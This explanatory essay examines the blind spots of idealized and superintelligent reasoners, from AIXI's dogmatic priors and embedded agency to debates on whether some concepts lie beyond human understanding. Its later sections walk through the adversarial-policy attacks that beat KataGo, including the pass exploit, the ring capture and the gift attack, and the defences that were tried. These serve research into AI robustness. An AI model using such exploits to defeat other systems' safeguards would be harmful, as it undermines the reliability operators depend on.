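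A superintelligence could still consider far more hypotheses than people do. It could run more and longer programs, and so notice many patterns that we miss, but it could not notice every computable pattern.

### Priors that stop a reasoner from looking

A reasoner can also miss the truth despite giving it a positive prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how this can happen to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI has a Solomonoff-style prior over the environments it might be in, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

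The prior depends on the programming language in which we write the hypotheses, since a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. When the task is only to predict a computable sequence, changing the language changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant, although the constant can be large. A poor choice of language can do more harm to an agent, because the agent's actions determine which evidence it will see.

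Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior". They choose any computable way of behaving, however poor, and give most of the probability to an environment that seems normal until the agent deviates from that behavior and gives no reward from then on. While the agent conforms, this environment and the normal one produce the same observations, so their relative probabilities never change.

For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the prior odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing environment. The agent then expects a reward of at most 1/101, or just under 0.01, from disobeying, so it conforms as long as it expects more than 0.01 from conforming. If the task is to predict bits and the prescribed behaviour gets only one bit in three right, the agent will keep getting one in three right, even though random guessing would get half of them right.

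This is a clear case of a blind spot. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly, so its forecasts give it no reason for doubt. It is wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, and it never finds out. If it could calculate faster, it would only confirm its belief that disobeying would bring less reward.

Leike and Hutter designed this prior so that it would cause trouble, and they call the programming language behind it unnatural. We could require a language into which some reference language translates easily, but nobody has found a neutral reference language.

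Another remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed an exploring agent whose performance approaches the best possible on average, whatever language we choose. But it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it cannot escape, because the best possible performance inside the trap is easy to achieve. Exploration is safer where no mistake is permanent. In one class of such environments, ordinary Bayesian agents that look far enough ahead eventually do as well as possible without any special remedy.

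### Worlds too large to be hypotheses

AIXI stands outside its environment, as a person playing a video game stands outside the game, but a real superintelligence would be part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that this makes the usual Bayesian picture impossible. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store a complete and accurate model of it. The true world therefore cannot be among its hypotheses, however open-minded the agent is.

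An agent whose hypotheses don't include the truth may still predict nearly as well as the best of them. But Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong. The agent's probabilities can swing back and forth forever, as they did with the fair coin. Its estimate of an average may be badly wrong, and it may misidentify hidden causes. Making the agent larger doesn't solve the problem, because it is still part of the world it is trying to model.

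This matters less if the agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. "This coin lands heads half the time" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything else. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that specify some features of the world and leave others open. The agent then plans for the worst case among the open possibilities. But an agent still has to decide which features to include. If a hidden magnet affects the coin only on Sundays, an agent whose hypotheses leave out the day of the week will miss the effect.

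Other agents cause a more specific problem. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that a computer can at least approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour can't be approximated that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if an environment contains two AIXI agents, neither has the true environment among its hypotheses.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives idealized agents access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. If a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle can answer at random. With the oracle, these agents can give positive probability to worlds that contain other agents as powerful as themselves. This removes the blind spot about equals, but only for agents with unlimited computing power.

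An agent could also treat its own actions as part of the world it tries to predict. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that does this. In their simplest environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the environment repeats that choice. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. Solomonoff-style probabilities can add up to less than one, and rescaling them to add up to exactly one lets the agent learn any deterministic environment, including this one. The proof also relies on an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them itself.

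*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski et al., 2025) starts from the assumption that an agent inside its world will always have too little capacity to model it fully. The paper therefore measures how well the agent keeps learning new predictions, rather than whether it reaches a final theory. In its tests, ordinary deep neural networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew larger.

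### What thinking harder can add

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses the Bayesian picture to argue that a machine could not make itself vastly more intelligent just by rewriting its own code. He lists four things that determine how well a reasoner predicts:

- **Accuracy.** No reasoner can do better than applying Bayes' theorem exactly.
- **Speed.** The hardware sets a maximum.
- **The prior.** It contains whatever the reasoner believes independently of data, so Benthall thinks the reasoner has no intelligent way to improve it.
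- **Data.** The reasoner has to interact with the world to get more, and the difficulty depends on the world.

Benthall concludes that such a machine would mainly need faster hardware and better data. More data is not always better, because a reasoner that learns perfectly from a biased sample may make worse predictions. He admits that the argument does not rule out a rapid increase in intelligence.

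Benthall's account fits the coin example up to a point, since neither accuracy nor speed would help the reasoner that allows only 30% and 70%. But that reasoner doesn't need new data either, because the 10,000 tosses it has already seen are more than enough to show that both hypotheses are wrong. It needs a new hypothesis or a way to notice that the old ones fit badly, and it could get either by thinking. His claim about the prior holds only for a reasoner that does nothing except apply Bayes' theorem.

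### Checks from outside the model

Gelman and Shalizi argue that good statisticians do more than update the probabilities of their hypotheses. They contrast the statistician with an imaginary "Bayesian agent", which assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly true and learns only by updating. The statistician knows that the model is false, at least in detail, and wants to find out where it fails.

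One method is the posterior predictive check. The statistician fits a model to the data, uses it to simulate new data sets of the same size, and compares them with the real one. In the coin example, the reasoner is almost certain that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so its simulations will nearly always contain between 6,800 and 7,200 heads, but the real data contain 5,050. The statistician can see from this that the model is wrong, even though nobody has yet suggested that the coin is fair.

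Gelman and his colleagues worked this way when they studied income and voting in the United States. Their first model assumed that richer people were more likely to vote Republican by the same amount in every state. Graphs of the survey data showed this was wrong, so they let the effect vary between states. They found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model failed too, especially across ethnic groups, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

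Adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses is difficult because Bayes' theorem then requires the probability of the data if none of the listed hypotheses is true. That probability is hard to estimate, and the value chosen can greatly change the probabilities of all the other hypotheses.

Somebody still has to choose which feature of the data to check, such as the number of heads. The improbability of the whole sequence doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong, because any particular sequence of 10,000 tosses is extremely improbable, even with a fair coin. Suppose the reasoner now believes that the coin is fair, but the tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. The number of heads is exactly 5,000, so the model passes that check. If the reasoner instead counts how often the result changes from one toss to the next, it will expect about 5,000 changes and find 9,999.

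Gelman and Shalizi recommend looking for errors that would spoil the particular conclusions one wants to draw. This is sensible, but it relies on the statistician to suspect the right kind of error. A reasoner can't check for everything either, because a good model will fail about ten of every 1,000 checks if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm.

In 1966 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf showed that one universal test can combine all computable tests for randomness. It eventually detects any pattern in a sequence that one of those tests would detect. But no computer can confirm that a sequence passes, because a pattern may always turn up later. A universal set of checks therefore has much the same problem as a universal prior.

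A superintelligence could run many more checks than a team of statisticians, allow for false alarms, and invent new hypotheses when a check failed. But if it is a computer program, the whole system, including its checks and its method of inventing hypotheses, is still a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which it fails. That sequence may be so hard to generate that the superintelligence never encounters it. A simpler pattern that none of its checks test for, like the magnet that works only on Sundays, seems more likely to cause errors.

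## Whether some concepts lie beyond any given mind

A reasoner that has overlooked a magnet can add it to its hypotheses later if it knows what a magnet is. A physician in 1700 could consider the hypothesis that bad air caused a fever, and reject it when people fell ill in clean country air. But the physician could not consider whether a virus caused the fever, because nobody yet had the concept of a virus. A teacher could have explained that concept to the physician in a few weeks, but could not have explained it to a dog.

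The physician's blind spot eventually disappeared. But if every mind resembles the dog in some respect, every mind has gaps that will remain no matter how long it thinks.

### Minds with a built-in structure

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought it hard to see how any mind could avoid such gaps. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that our inborn makeup limits the kinds of problems we can solve. He argued that anything that learns must have some internal structure, which a brick, for example, lacks, and that it is hard to imagine a structure that allows every possible belief. The argument does not depend on neurons or evolution, so it would apply to a superintelligence too.

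Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that a mind's structure rules out some ways of representing the world, but denies that it must put any part of the world beyond that mind's understanding. Suppose one mind can only draw and another can only do algebra. The first draws a circle with a pair of compasses, and the second writes x² + y² = 25. Neither can form the other's description, but both have understood the circle. There may still be things we can't understand, but Vlerick argues that the fact that our minds have a structure doesn't prove it. This seems right, and it reduces Fodor's argument to a reasonable suspicion.

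Colin McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that people can never solve that problem. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot reach that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind that works as Hume thought ours did, with every idea a copy of something perceived. Such a mind might notice that puddles dry up and wonder why, but it could never explain it, because it could not think about atoms.

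McGinn believes we are in this position with consciousness. Introspection shows us our experiences and science shows us nerve cells, but he argues that neither can show us the property of the brain that connects the two. He is sure that this property exists and is not miraculous.

If McGinn is right, this gap is a known limit, because we can feel the puzzle. Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, replied that the monkey, unlike us, is not puzzled by electrons, because it cannot understand the question either. He wanted McGinn to produce a creature that definitely understood some question but definitely could never understand the answer. McGinn had offered the example of a man born blind, who he said could not grasp what it is like to see red, but Dennett thought McGinn had assumed this without arguing for it. One of McGinn's own examples also counts against him. John Locke concluded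 in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong.

Dennett accepts that humans may never understand some things. His main complaint is that McGinn ignores what people can do with tools. He argues that people could not grasp even long division without pencil and paper, and he considers language the greatest tool of all. Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky had both celebrated our ability to parse an infinite number of sentences, so Dennett asked why we could not understand the sentences that solve the problem of consciousness.

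However, a language can have infinitely many sentences and still not cover every subject. A language whose only words are "Ann", "Bob", "and" and "is taller than" has infinitely many sentences, none of them about electrons. We could add the word "electron", but somebody would first have to form the concept, and McGinn doubts that people can always do that.

### Ants, campfires and asking a successor

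Nobody can give an example of a concept that no human could form, because describing it would require forming it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer faces this difficulty in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that people could not have dreamed of. Instead of an example, he uses an analogy, imagining memoirs by humans who serve ants.

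In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction when they kill an anteater near an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, drop them beside the colonies and spear them, usually in time to protect the ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and even afterwards nobody can explain anteater farms to them. In another memoir, the humans are only allowed to give advice. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and many ants die of a fungus.

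A sceptic would question the analogy's assumption that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above ants. Conitzer considers whether people could, with enough effort and help, follow anything a superintelligence knew. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near our limit, since people have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it in a century. This is weak evidence, because physicists understand the theory well enough to make very accurate predictions with it. But Conitzer is right that we should not expect examples of concepts beyond our grasp, since we would have none even if many existed.

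In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, David Wolpert (2022) asks what we can say about questions we lack the concepts to state. His theorems about prediction, by contrast, concern questions we can state. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had 90 million years ago, but everyone understands the question. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of a question at all. Wolpert asks whether we lack some other idea as basic as that of a question.

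He finds a clue in the form of human mathematics. Every proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and so is every sentence that people use to talk to each other. Language developed for purposes such as boasting around the campfire after a hunt. Wolpert thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if it also had exactly the form needed to describe all of reality. It seems at least as likely to him that we notice only the part of reality that fits. An ant that could think only in scent trails might also marvel at how well scent trails described the universe. (He acknowledges that his essay is itself a finite string of symbols, so by its own argument it may be missing something.)

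Wolpert also argues that evolution gave us only as much brain as we needed to survive, because brains use a lot of energy. That would not apply to a superintelligence designed by engineers. But a digital computer also works only with finite strings of symbols, so if their form is a limit, greater intelligence on such a machine would not change it. It is hard to say how much this matters, because a proof of a few lines can show that the endless decimal expansion of √2 never repeats. Wolpert answers that such reasoning only refers to infinite things, which our minds do not directly encompass.

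He suggests several ways around the limit. We might build a computer that can do things no Turing machine can, learn to talk to whales, or hear from extraterrestrials. He also expects that within 50 to 100 years we will have successors, artificial or biological, who can conceive of more than we can. We could then ask them what we had been missing.

Conitzer's advisers suggest how a conversation with our successors might go. The successors might tell us that there were ideas we could not form, and we might have good reason to believe them. We would then know that we had the limit, much as a colour-blind person knows that others can tell red from green, but we still would not have the ideas. The successors would have the same question about themselves. Wolpert imagines them glimpsing a further kind of mathematics that we could not even describe as a possibility, and says he has no real idea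 what this means.

### Deutsch's case that people can understand anything

The British physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks that there is nothing of this kind for our successors to tell us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

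1. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. The human brain is a general-purpose computer in this sense.
3. So a brain's hardware limits it only in speed and memory, and people can add more of both. They have done so for centuries with pencil and paper.
4. Thinking is a matter of running programs, so no kind of thought requires hardware that people could not have.
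5. People can create new explanations. Deutsch believes that this ability arrived in a single jump and has no upper limit, so whoever has it can in principle reach every explanation.

If this is right, a superintelligence might understand in a second what takes us a century, but it could not understand anything that we could not. In *David Deutsch*, a later interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch to defend this claim. Deutsch considered the suggestion that mathematical insight depends on a special part of the brain, which some creatures lack. He said that part would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that produced the same signals could do the same job.

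In his book, Deutsch also answers the astronomer Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can help. If no computer could help, he argues, Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

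That last reply is too quick, because the world may be explicable even if we cannot explain all of it. A monkey cannot understand electrons, yet there is nothing supernatural about them. McGinn says that whatever connects the brain with consciousness is likewise natural but beyond human understanding.

### Running a program and understanding it

The steps about hardware are fairly persuasive, at least if the mind is a kind of computation. But someone can run a program without understanding what it does. Suppose an alien mind performs 10¹⁵ basic operations per second, and we have its complete program. A person carrying out one operation per second with pencil and paper would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the alien's thought, and would still have no idea what the alien had been thinking about.

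Deutsch would presumably add hardware to the person's brain rather than give them a pencil. If the new hardware worked well with the old, the enlarged person might well understand the alien. That would show that a human could become something that understands the alien, which is a weaker claim than that humans already understand it. Conitzer excludes such additions from his argument, so his disagreement with Deutsch is partly about who counts as "us".

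A mind also has to find the right program before it can run it. Deutsch told Patel that one could probably give an ape a fully human intellect by intricately changing its neurons. The ape's hardware would then be good enough for quantum theory, but no ape has discovered it, because apes lack the necessary software. So universal hardware doesn't make its owner a universal explainer. Human software can clearly do much more than an ape's, but that doesn't show that it can do everything. Deutsch thinks it can because he knows of no plausible argument for intermediate levels between an ape's abilities and universal ones, though he describes this part of his view as a guess and a tentative assumption.

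Patel objected that, according to a literacy survey, more than a fifth of American adults cannot do tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He doubted that they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that nothing in their hardware prevents it, except in people with brain damage. He said they would need to want it enough and to learn a great deal of the surrounding culture first. He may be right, but then "can understand" includes things that many people will never understand.

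*Epistemic boundedness* (1993) distinguishes lacking the concepts for a hypothesis from being limited in syntax, in the ability to come up with explanations, or in physical resources. A mind could have every concept it needed and still never think of the right combination.

How much would a faster search help? Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example of how quickly provable statements multiply. Start with ten of them and join every pair with "and", which gives about 100 new statements. Joining those in pairs gives about 10,000. After j rounds, the number is roughly

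10^(2^j),

which is 10³² after five rounds and 10⁶⁴ after six. If one reasoner has just enough time to write out the fifth round, another that is a trillion times faster will run out of time long before it finishes the sixth.

Almost all of these statements are worthless, and much of intelligence consists in ignoring them. A superintelligence would presumably be far better at this than we are. But it would have to use its present concepts to judge what was worth exploring, so it could pass over an important idea that looked worthless. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that AI systems will always leave some directions untouched, so people will still have mathematics to explore.

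Deutsch can accept all of this, since he claims only that no explanation is permanently out of reach. If that is true, a superintelligence could remove any particular gap in its concepts, given enough time. It would still have gaps at any given moment, and it would not know what they were.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding our grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed even to conceive of good alternatives to their theories, and that we are probably still failing to do so. Votsis explains in a review that the missing theories were about as well supported by the evidence of the time as the theories that scientists accepted.

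Stanford's main case studies are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868, Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's traits to its offspring. Parent and offspring might instead resemble each other because both grow from the same hereditary material, which passes through the reproductive cells and takes nothing from the rest of the body. This idea would have explained much of the same evidence, but on Stanford's reading Darwin did not think of it. If he had considered and rejected it, he could have returned to it when his own theory ran into trouble.

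In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) describes Stanford's argument as combining two older arguments. One is that the same evidence can support different theories, and the other is that many once-accepted theories have turned out to be false. Philosophers who trust science often answer these older arguments by pointing out that good theories are rarely wrong about everything. Darwin, for instance, was right that something material passes from parent to offspring. An unconceived alternative may therefore correct only part of what a scientist believes.

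A superintelligence would have some advantages over Darwin. It could assign a million copies of itself to look for alternatives, including unfashionable ones that would ruin a human scientist's career. It could also check much faster than a scientist whether a new theory fits the old evidence. These advantages should considerably shrink the blind spots that arise because few people are looking for alternatives. They would help less when an alternative needs a new concept, because copies that learned from the same data would tend to have the same concepts and overlook the same things.

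We therefore cannot use Stanford's history to estimate how often a superintelligence would fail. That history covers small communities of people with similar educations, and a reasoner that searched much more widely might do much better. But such a reasoner would also work on harder questions, for which nobody has a record yet.

### Estimating what is missing

Wolpert tries to estimate the chance that humans can understand everything by looking at other species. No other species we know of can understand all of our science. Laplace's rule predicts the next case from past ones. If we apply it to a billion such species, the chance that the next one can understand everything is about one in a billion. Humans count as the next species in this estimate because we cannot judge our own case.

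Wolpert calls this argument crude. An observer applying the same rule a million years ago would have concluded that no species would ever write down a proof, since none ever had. The rule is unreliable when the new case differs from the old ones in a way that matters, and a superintelligence would differ from earlier minds at least as much as we differ from other animals.

A superintelligence could use its own record to estimate how many of its theories have equally good alternatives it hasn't thought of. Suppose that for 30 of its last 100 theories, it later thought of an alternative that fitted the original evidence equally well. If its current theories are similar, it should expect about 30% of them to have such an alternative. The true figure may be much higher, because the record leaves out any alternatives it still hasn't thought of.

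It could also use a method that Alan Turing and the British statistician I. J. Good developed for estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. Suppose 1,000 independent searches each produce one explanation of some puzzling data, and 40 of the explanations turn up only once. The chance that another search will produce a new explanation is then about 40/1,000, or 4%. If every explanation has turned up many times, the searches have probably found nearly every explanation that such searches can find.

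This calculation does not cover explanations that such searches cannot produce. An insect collector who goes out only by day can use it to estimate the chance that her next catch will be a new species, but not to estimate how many species fly only at night.

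## What superhuman game programs fail to see

A Go program that learns by playing against itself is much like the insect collector. It practises on millions of positions from its own games and rarely sees any others. The best Go programs play far better than any human, and the rules determine the winner, so researchers can test whether such ability still leaves blind spots.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

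KataGo, which David Wu developed and published in 2019, combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. The search explores how the game might continue, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Researchers measure search in visits, each of which adds roughly one position.

### How a bad player beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary, a program meant to beat KataGo. The adversary learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

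The first adversary exploited how a game of Go is scored after both players pass. Human players agree on which surrounded stones can't be saved and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo had learned leave them on the board. The adversary scattered such stones across KataGo's territory, which kept that territory from counting. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too and won with the one small corner it held. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search.

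Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But when they trained a new adversary against it, the new one exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

The new adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million, although the last figure comes from only 50 games. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

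When KataGo loses to the adversary, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent.

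### Why a human sees the danger

The attack begins with a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo surrounds them with a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. Each side can now win by capturing the other's group first.

Suppose the small group has three liberties and the ring has eight, with none in common. KataGo needs three moves to capture the small group, so it can safely play elsewhere for a while. The adversary fills the ring's liberties one at a time. An amateur who keeps count captures the small group before the ring is down to two. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it can no longer capture the small group in time.

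Wu suggested an explanation based on the convolutional network that KataGo used. In such a network, each point on the board receives information only from nearby points, so information crosses the board by passing from neighbour to neighbour. People standing in a line can count themselves in a similar way. The person at the left end whispers "one" to the next, who whispers "two", and so on. If they stand in a circle, nobody is at the end, and the number can keep growing as it goes round. KataGo might similarly count a ring's liberties more than once and evaluate the ring as safe.

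Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this, together with a shortage of rings in KataGo's training games, explained the problem. He also found that KataGo stopped misjudging many of these positions when he broke the ring, even if the small group inside remained surrounded.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. This worked well against the original attack. The project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the May 2023 network beat the original ring adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. But after the adversary trained further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games against the same network playing at 4,096 visits.

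In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own against adversarial attacks.

The researchers first attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had trained on ring positions for a year. One adversary beat it with a new kind of ring. Another beat it without a ring, using what they call the gift attack. Go has a rule against recreating an earlier board position, because otherwise some games would never end. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly offers the adversary two stones, which a human player would not do. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but the rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives.

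Wu found that the network's judgments of these positions did not change when he changed the rule about repetition. He guessed that the same arrangement of stones is fairly common in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters, so KataGo had learned to ignore it. In February 2024 he added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which beat the May 2024 network.

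For their own first defence, they alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but still often lost to the latest one. They also trained a fresh adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions of KataGo. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

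Finally, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. At 32,768 visits, the transformer program reached about the level of the top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 78% of its games to a retrained ring adversary, even with twice as much search. So the convolutional network cannot be the only cause, and Wu's explanation is at best incomplete. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training against a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

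The table gives the main results, all from Tseng and colleagues, including their later estimates for the earlier attacks. The last column compares the total computing power used to train the adversary with the total for the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | Ring | 97% | 10% |
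| KataGo, June 2022 | 10 million | Ring | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring | 59% | 26% |
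| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

Retraining the original adversary for the last attack took less computing power than training the transformer program. The attack looks more demanding because it built on that adversary, which had already used about four times as much computing power as the transformer program.

Different adversaries attacked the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, so these results do not show that KataGo got worse between those dates. Wu wrote in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* in 2023 that the newest network had "improved a lot" at understanding ring positions. After the 2024 experiments, he commented that such positions vary enormously, for example in the size of the ring and the number of liberties each group has. He thought that too little of KataGo's skill in ordinary fights carries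 over to rings, so it still makes many mistakes, including in positions that people find simple. Each adversary finds one or two of these mistakes and has no incentive to find more.

KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks are significantly stronger at almost the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. But nobody seems to have published a test of them against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to assume that a transformer would be immune, although it involved much less training than KataGo's.

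### What moved and what shrank

In most of these cases, after somebody corrected one blind spot, the next attack exploited another that was already there. The ring adversary beat KataGo with and without the patch against early passing, so KataGo had both weaknesses from the start, and researchers first found the one that was easier to exploit.

In the nine rounds of training, the later adversaries beat the earlier versions of KataGo as well as the version they had trained against, so the errors they exploited were already there. Each round had corrected some of these errors and left others. The training shrank the blind spot, but it also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, KataGo after nine rounds lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from.

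The gift attack is harder to classify. It was new to the researchers, but older networks may have had the same weakness before anyone looked for it. Wu's explanation suggests they did, because the repetition rule has always been unimportant in ordinary games.

The best evidence that blind spots move comes from KataGo's early history. Wang and colleagues tried their attacks on networks from different stages of its training, all without search. An adversary that beat a very early network did poorly against later ones, while the adversary that beat the latest network did poorly against the very early one. As KataGo improved, it apparently lost one weakness and acquired another. The evidence is not conclusive, because an attack works only if KataGo plays the moves that set it up. The early network might misjudge rings as badly as the latest one does but never build one.

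### A simple game that is hard to learn

KataGo misjudges rings of stones partly because so few appeared in its training. In Nim, a program can fail even though the relevant positions come up constantly.

Nim starts with several heaps of objects. The players take turns, and each removes one or more objects from a single heap. Whoever takes the last object wins. To find out who is winning, we write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. Here are heaps of 3, 5 and 6:

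| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every column has an even number of 1s, so the player to move will lose against correct play. Any move changes the digits of exactly one heap, so it makes at least one column odd. The opponent can always make every column even again. The empty board also counts as even, so the opponent takes the last object. If the heaps are 3, 5 and 7 instead, the last column has three 1s, and the player to move wins by taking one object from the heap of 7.

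In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis trained programs to play Nim in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method, on which KataGo is based. With five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, the program's network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time. With a sixth heap of 11, its accuracy was a little over 60%. With a seventh heap of 13, it was close to 50%, no better than guessing.

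Search did not correct the network's errors. The seven-heap game has three winning opening moves, and the program identified none of them after more than four million simulated continuations. Even with five heaps, it failed badly in some positions. From heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven objects from the heap of 9. The network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight. The search mostly explores moves to which the network gives high probability, and it still had not settled on the winning move after four million simulations.

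Zhou and Riis think game programs struggle with Nim because parity, whether a number is odd or even, is hard to learn. We can cover a corner of a Go board and still have a good idea of who is ahead, but covering one heap in Nim may leave us with no idea, because a single hidden digit can turn a win into a loss. A network that learns by gradually improving rough guesses therefore has little to start from.

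Two further experiments support this explanation. In five-heap Nim, the program's preferred move was right about twice as often when Zhou and Riis replaced its network with lookup tables. They also tried a version of the game in which each player may take objects only from certain heaps. The best strategy there is to take one object at a time, to avoid running out of moves, and the original program learned this within ten rounds of training.

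The experiments leave open the possibility that such a program could master Nim, and Zhou and Riis do not claim otherwise. Their network processes the heaps in order, although the order does not matter, and another design might do better. But their results do show how misleading a program's rating against its earlier versions can be. Each program's rating generally rose during training, although with seven heaps it eventually levelled off. Someone who looked only at the seven-heap rating would have seen steady progress for most of the training, while the network's evaluations of positions were little better than chance.

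### Strong play and perfect play

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which can get the best result from the normal starting position against any opponent, from an expert, which can choose the best move in any position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two objects and 100 heaps of one. The first player should take both objects from the heap of two, and will then win whatever happens, because each later move removes exactly one of the 100 remaining heaps. A program that has learned only this first move is a champion. If we remove some of the single objects before the game starts, the right move depends on whether an odd or even number remains, and the champion may choose the wrong one.

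In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) made a similar comparison in Connect Four and Chomp. An exact solver can calculate the best moves in both games, so they could check their program's play without relying on an opponent to expose its mistakes.

In Connect Four, the program chose a best move 79% of the time, but it played none of 60 games perfectly. Its first mistake came, on average, at about the second move. It played these games against itself, so its opponent was unlikely to detect the mistakes.

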